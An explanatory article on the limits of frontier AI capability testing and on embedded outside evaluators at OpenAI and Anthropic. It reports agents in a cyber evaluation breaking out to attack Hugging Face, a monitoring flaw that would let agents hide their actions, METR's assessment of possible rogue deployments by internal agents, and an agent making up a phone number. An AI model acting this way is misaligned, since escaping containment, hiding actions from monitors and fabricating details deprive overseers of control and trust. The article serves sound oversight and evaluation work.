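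In *RSIGym* (2026), Claude Opus 5 improved a scaffold without changing the model's weights, and the number of command-line tasks solved rose from 6 to 10 out of 30. That increase could easily be chance, and Opus 5 developed the scaffold on the same tasks used to score it.

*HarnessX* is somewhat reassuring about frontier models, because stronger models tended to gain less and their remaining failures increasingly needed task-specific fixes. But testers can't assume that a strong model has little left to gain, because GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models available, gained more than 35 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a scaffold that preserved its reasoning.

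Falling prices can have the same effect as a better scaffold. In the threshold case, an attacker who can spend $4 per attempt gets 20 million tokens at 20 cents per million, which gives a 23% success rate. At 4 cents per million, $4 would buy 100 million tokens, and the success rate would rise to about 35% if the curve continued in a straight line. A new tool, such as a public program that finds login faults and passes them to the model, can also have this effect.

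### How testers and developers allow for the gap

One way to allow for improvements that testers didn't find is the safety margin that METR asks evaluators to vouch for.

Suppose a tester in the threshold case can use only 10 million tokens per attempt but expects attackers to use 50 million. The larger budget adds 12.5 percentage points to the success rate, so the tester should lower the danger threshold from 20% to 7.5%. Ruling out a rate above 7.5% with 95% confidence takes 39 straight failures, or up to 390 million tokens. Testing at the full 50 million takes only 14 failures but up to 700 million tokens. Using the lower threshold reduces the maximum token use by almost half, but it relies on knowing how steeply the success rate rises with the token budget, and the rise is often steeper for newer models.

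Developers also use easier tasks as an early warning. If a model can't yet do something that a dangerous attack requires, they assume it is still some way from being able to carry out the attack. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this assumption can fail. The model may be closer than expected and become able to carry out the attack between two rounds of testing. Or it may gain both abilities at once, for example because a new scaffold improves both.

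Easier tasks also stop being useful as models improve. AISI says that the best models now frequently complete apprentice-level hacking tasks, and that success on Irregular's hard tasks has risen from almost zero to about 60%. When a model passes the easy tasks, the tester has to judge the real threat more directly.

Trends across earlier models provide a check that doesn't depend on one short test, and METR relied partly on them for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a new model scores far below the trend, poor elicitation is a likely reason. But trends can't rule out a sudden jump, and if testers under-elicited the earlier models too, the trend will be too low.

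The most direct approach is to match the tester's effort to what attackers could put in. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether 12 developers' published safety policies address this and two related questions.

| What the policy should cover | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation that matches realistic attackers | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five developers at 0% |
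| Later gains from fine-tuning, scaffolds and similar methods | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven developers at 10% or below |
| Changes outside the model, such as cheaper elicitation | Google DeepMind 50%, Meta 25% | Ten developers at 10% or below |

OpenAI scored highest on the first question because its policy describes several elicitation methods in detail. Anthropic and Microsoft acknowledged the need to match realistic attackers but gave no numbers, so an outsider can't tell whether either developer has in mind someone with $36 or a government with $10 million.

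Most of the policies score lower on what happens after the initial tests. Microsoft's does commit the company to retesting models at least every six months to check for gains from fine-tuning and new tools. The scores measure only what developers wrote, so a developer with a vague policy may still test its models well. The scores also apply to the policies in force at the time, and developers revise their policies.

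### Whether present tests are too alarming

Tests can also overstate danger. If they often do, developers may delay useful models or add unnecessary safeguards, and people may start to ignore the warnings.

Test tasks are tidier than real ones. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) note in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that when a task is precise enough for a benchmark, developers can also train a model to do it. The model may then do well on the benchmark and badly on messier work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which an agent wrote working code that still needed a lot of human effort before anyone could use it in a real project.

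Scores rise further if testers tune the scaffold on the scored tasks, give feedback that a real attacker wouldn't get, or miss the kind of shortcuts that *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes.

Suppose a model breaks into the test server in 30% of attempts. On a real server, the attacker also has to avoid detection, which works half the time, and turn the access into something valuable, which works 40% of the time. The overall success rate is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%, so the test score overstates the chance of a successful attack on any one company by a factor of five. But a criminal who attacks 100 similar companies would still expect about six successes.

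The best evidence that tests have overstated the danger comes from the laboratory trial in which novices gained little from language models. That result doesn't easily apply to hacking, where a model can do most of the work itself.

However, untidy real-world steps don't always stop a model. Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which meant signing the app, writing a privacy policy, completing Apple's forms and getting through review. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. It also made up a phone number for the review. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing the app and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had finished its review. One success doesn't show how reliable the agent is.

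An attacker can also help an agent past a spurious failure, for example by solving a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to block bots) or clicking an awkward button. Evaluators running hundreds of attempts can't step in each time, so they record failures that a real attacker would have avoided.

The same score may therefore overstate what a typical novice will achieve on a first try and understate what a determined attacker can achieve with money, patience and many targets. Critics who call the tests too alarming have a good case when a developer treats a benchmark score as a forecast of ordinary use. Their case is much weaker when the question is whether a model falls below a capability threshold, because the threshold concerns what someone could get the model to do.

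Published studies in which AI fails at practical work are also weaker reassurance than they seem. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The median paper used models that trailed the best available at the time of testing by about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag was about a third as large among the 18% of papers that stated when they ran their tests. About half of the abstracts still drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat the tests with newer models, so some of the failures may well persist.

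## Longer and deeper access for outside evaluators

A law or contract could guarantee testers a minimum time with each model, such as the month that METR estimates for its elicitation procedure. But a longer test period helps little if the developer sets a low rate limit. A tester allowed 2 million tokens a minute could use 11.5 billion in four days of continuous use, while one limited to a tenth of that rate could use only 8.6 billion in thirty days. The tester with a month would have time to read more transcripts but fewer tokens for long attempts.

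Higher rate limits shorten the test run but not the time people need to read the results. If a full pass takes 6.2 days and three people then need two working days to go through the failed attempts, the total is about eight days. With ten times the rate limit, the pass takes about 15 hours and the total falls to under three days. Raising the limit again would save at most another 15 hours, so the tester would need more readers to finish much sooner.

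An earlier checkpoint helps only if testers can also repeat the important tests on the final model, and developers don't always leave time for that. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) gives an example. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5, and that its own tests showed the launch version blocking every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards). The UK's AI Security Institute could not run the tests needed to check this, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account.

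A useful guarantee would therefore cover both access to the final checkpoint and the rate limit. At 2 million tokens a minute, one week with the final checkpoint is just long enough to run all 71 tasks in the earlier example once. Three weeks with an early checkpoint beforehand would give the team time to prepare.

Retesting after release addresses the separate problem that people keep finding better scaffolds and prompts, as outside developers did for o1-preview. If a retest reveals a new danger, the model's developer can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Once the weights have been published, however, people will already have copies, and the retest can only serve as a warning.

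### Why release can be the wrong moment to test

All of these remedies except retesting assume that the danger begins when the public gets the model. METR disputed this in its January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. A developer may use a new model internally for months before releasing it. During that time someone could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could do damage while doing the company's own work.

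In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), which examines OpenAI's conduct since its restructuring, treats the breach as a failure in testing an unreleased model. Even a perfect month-long test just before release would have started too late to prevent the breach.

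The breach also complicates the case for longer tests. A hacking test with a larger token budget and fewer safeguards reveals more of what a model can do, but it gives the model more opportunity to attack something outside the test, so anyone who asks for more elicitation must also ask for better containment.

The outsiders who investigated the breach also ran short of time. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, at first had two days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing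 key details.

#### Testing during training

Outside testers could catch some problems earlier by testing several checkpoints during training. This would also make the final score easier to interpret. Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of hacking tasks at the first checkpoint, 15% at the second and 4% at the last. It may have lost the skill, but it is at least as likely that late training made it refuse more often or changed how it formats its tool calls. The drop gives the tester a reason to investigate, whereas someone who saw only the last checkpoint might just record the 4%.

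Testing every checkpoint takes more work, because testers must run the tasks and read the results each time. They can reduce this by running a small fixed set of tasks on every checkpoint and the full set only on the last one or after a sudden change in results.

#### Assessing the company instead of the model

METR has also tried assessing several companies at a set time, regardless of what they were releasing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than companies had given evaluators in earlier outside evaluations. METR asked whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or control. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity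 to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

Testing a single new model could hardly have supported that conclusion, which depends on the company's security and monitoring as well as its models' capabilities. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic assessments of this kind much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing one model at its public release. The release date still matters a great deal for misuse, because most would-be attackers first get the model then. Periodic assessments would therefore have to run alongside release tests.

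### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside the company has to take less on trust. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from outside, it had to ask OpenAI whether better elicitation techniques existed and assume the answer was true. An embedded evaluator could look through the internal results or ask the engineer who ran the experiments.

Evaluators first tried longer and deeper access on a small scale from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI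 said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators weren't allowed to disclose those redactions separately. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything important.

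#### Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. In October, Anthropic gave METR standing access at that level, Reuters reported. Six METR researchers have this access. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can redact defined kinds of information.

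On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies how AI systems behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The AI commentator Zvi quotes the main terms from OpenAI and Apollo.

| Agreement | What the evaluator examines | Length and staff | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
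| Anthropic and METR | – | Standing arrangement, six researchers | Employee-level | No veto, but defined redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, six people | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, some researchers | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
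| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | – |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some researchers | Nothing on models that only OpenAI uses |
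| OpenAI and Goodfire | Training runs, through the models' internal activity | – | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. These terms are better than those of the summer pilot, under which readers couldn't learn of a gap at all. But OpenAI can still keep the fact from the public if no record of it exists.

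#### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics say these terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators' access is very narrow, that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. This requirement might well deter employees from contacting Apollo about safety problems.

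OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Zvi adds that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, though he welcomes the agreements as a first step. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that in his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He said no colleague could explain why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment.

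OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the list. These points are fair, but they don't answer the criticism, because an ordinary employee would not have to ask. Judging by the published terms, the critics are right that OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised.

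The agreements also do little to lengthen short capability tests before release. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. METR can run elicitation experiments within one training run, but none of the four evaluators is tasked with measuring how well a finished model can hack or help someone make a pathogen. An outside biology tester could still get only four business days with the next model.

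### What METR learned in eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic's pace of development is the best example so far of what long access can produce. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, because a rapid speed-up could produce dangerous abilities sooner than anyone had prepared for. It wasn't judging whether any particular model was safe to release. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the study began well before the company's embedded-evaluator programme and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

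The evaluators worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analysis choices, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier models scored lower than they should have, which would make the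 later progress look faster than it was.

#### What outsiders could not have seen

METR's figures include models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models can argue that the rate of progress hasn't changed, apart from a single jump. Including the internal models makes that argument much harder to defend.

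Access to private documents also showed how much a public statement had left out. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version, which was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but "roughly two" would have given readers a more accurate impression.

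The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

The length of the study mattered too. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. But its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, according to a German translation of its summary in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. If the study had ended after two weeks, METR might have published a view it later gave up. Because of these changes, it isn't confident that its latest view is right.

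#### What remained impossible to check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list important evidence it could not discuss. It also acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same documents might have reached a different conclusion.

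McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the information was redacted because it is commercially sensitive and because it could show other developers how to go faster. Readers can't tell which reason explains a particular redaction, since information that would help a rival go faster is usually commercially sensitive too.

Some of the evidence would be weak even without redactions. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This isn't necessarily inconsistent with a doubling of overall progress. If AI makes a share *f* of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

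1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/12),

which equals 2 when *f* is about 55%. But people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken them without help, and METR itself found these reports hard to interpret. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and called that judgement substantially uncertain.

Long access therefore gave METR a much better informed opinion, which it could only partly share. It would help if a second evaluator independently examined the same private evidence, because readers could at least see whether the two teams agreed.

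### What rules and voluntary standards ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, is the closest thing to an elicitation standard. Under the code, signatories should match the elicitation that relevant misusers could manage, which is close to METR's view of what a test should achieve. They should also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they look for such evaluators and find none. A four-day testing window would be hard to reconcile with the elicitation requirement if the likely attacker has months.

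The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several developers signed in September 2026, is looser. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord, which include independent assessments of its safety controls. OpenAI settled the scope, length and access separately with each evaluator, which suggests the accord leaves those terms to the companies. An assessment of safety controls also needn't include a capability test.

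Evaluators have begun to write their own standards. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions one called AEF-1, which covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency. AVERI, an organisation that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has proposed four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI argues that credible audits require deep access. Readers could use levels like these to judge how much to trust a clean result, since "an outside group tested the model" can describe either four days of prompting or four months inside the company.

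### Developers' objections and evaluators' replies

Developers worry that evaluators working inside a company could take its secrets to a rival. During the summer pilot, OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. METR also restricts information among its own staff. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they refer to by a codename.

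The worry about security is still reasonable. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator with employee-level access at several developers would be a much more attractive target, because a single break-in could expose secrets from all of them. Working on the developer's premises and devices reduces this risk, but it lets the developer watch the evaluator work.

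Evaluators also have test tasks to keep secret. MINT Research quotes Google DeepMind researchers describing a system in which Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This would suit a fixed set of biology questions, but it seems harder to use for long agent tasks, where someone has to diagnose faults by reading what the model did.

Delay creates a more direct conflict of interest, because every week of testing can hold back a product while rivals release theirs. Embedded evaluators can reduce the delay by starting early, but they can't eliminate it. A minimum testing time for all developers would at least keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones.

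The shortage of qualified testers limits all of these remedies. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. If five developers each released four models a year, and each model needed that much outside work, the total would be about 540 person-weeks, or 12 people working full time. Covering hacking, biology, chemistry, autonomy and deception with separate teams of that size would take 60 people. The industry could easily pay them, but few people can do the work, and the developers compete to hire those who can.

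#### Who pays and who decides

Money is one threat to evaluators' independence. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts free access and tokens from the companies, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so it could probably operate without any one developer's cooperation. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Zvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks a lot like contract work.

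Even if METR refuses payment, it still depends on developers for access, because it can't study an unreleased model without their consent. METR's Frontier Risk Report acknowledges that METR's reliance on good relations with the companies affected how it ran the process and handled disagreements over redactions. Embedding may increase this dependence, because a team that loses its place inside a company also loses months of accumulated knowledge and contacts. It therefore has more reason to avoid a quarrel than a tester who would lose access to one model and miss one report.

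An agreement can reduce the pressure by running for a fixed period that the developer can't cut short, letting the evaluator choose its own questions, and guaranteeing its right to say what it was refused. Apollo's agreement partly guarantees that right. But when an agreement expires, the developer can still choose a more agreeable evaluator. Only a legal requirement to admit evaluators whom someone else selects would change that.
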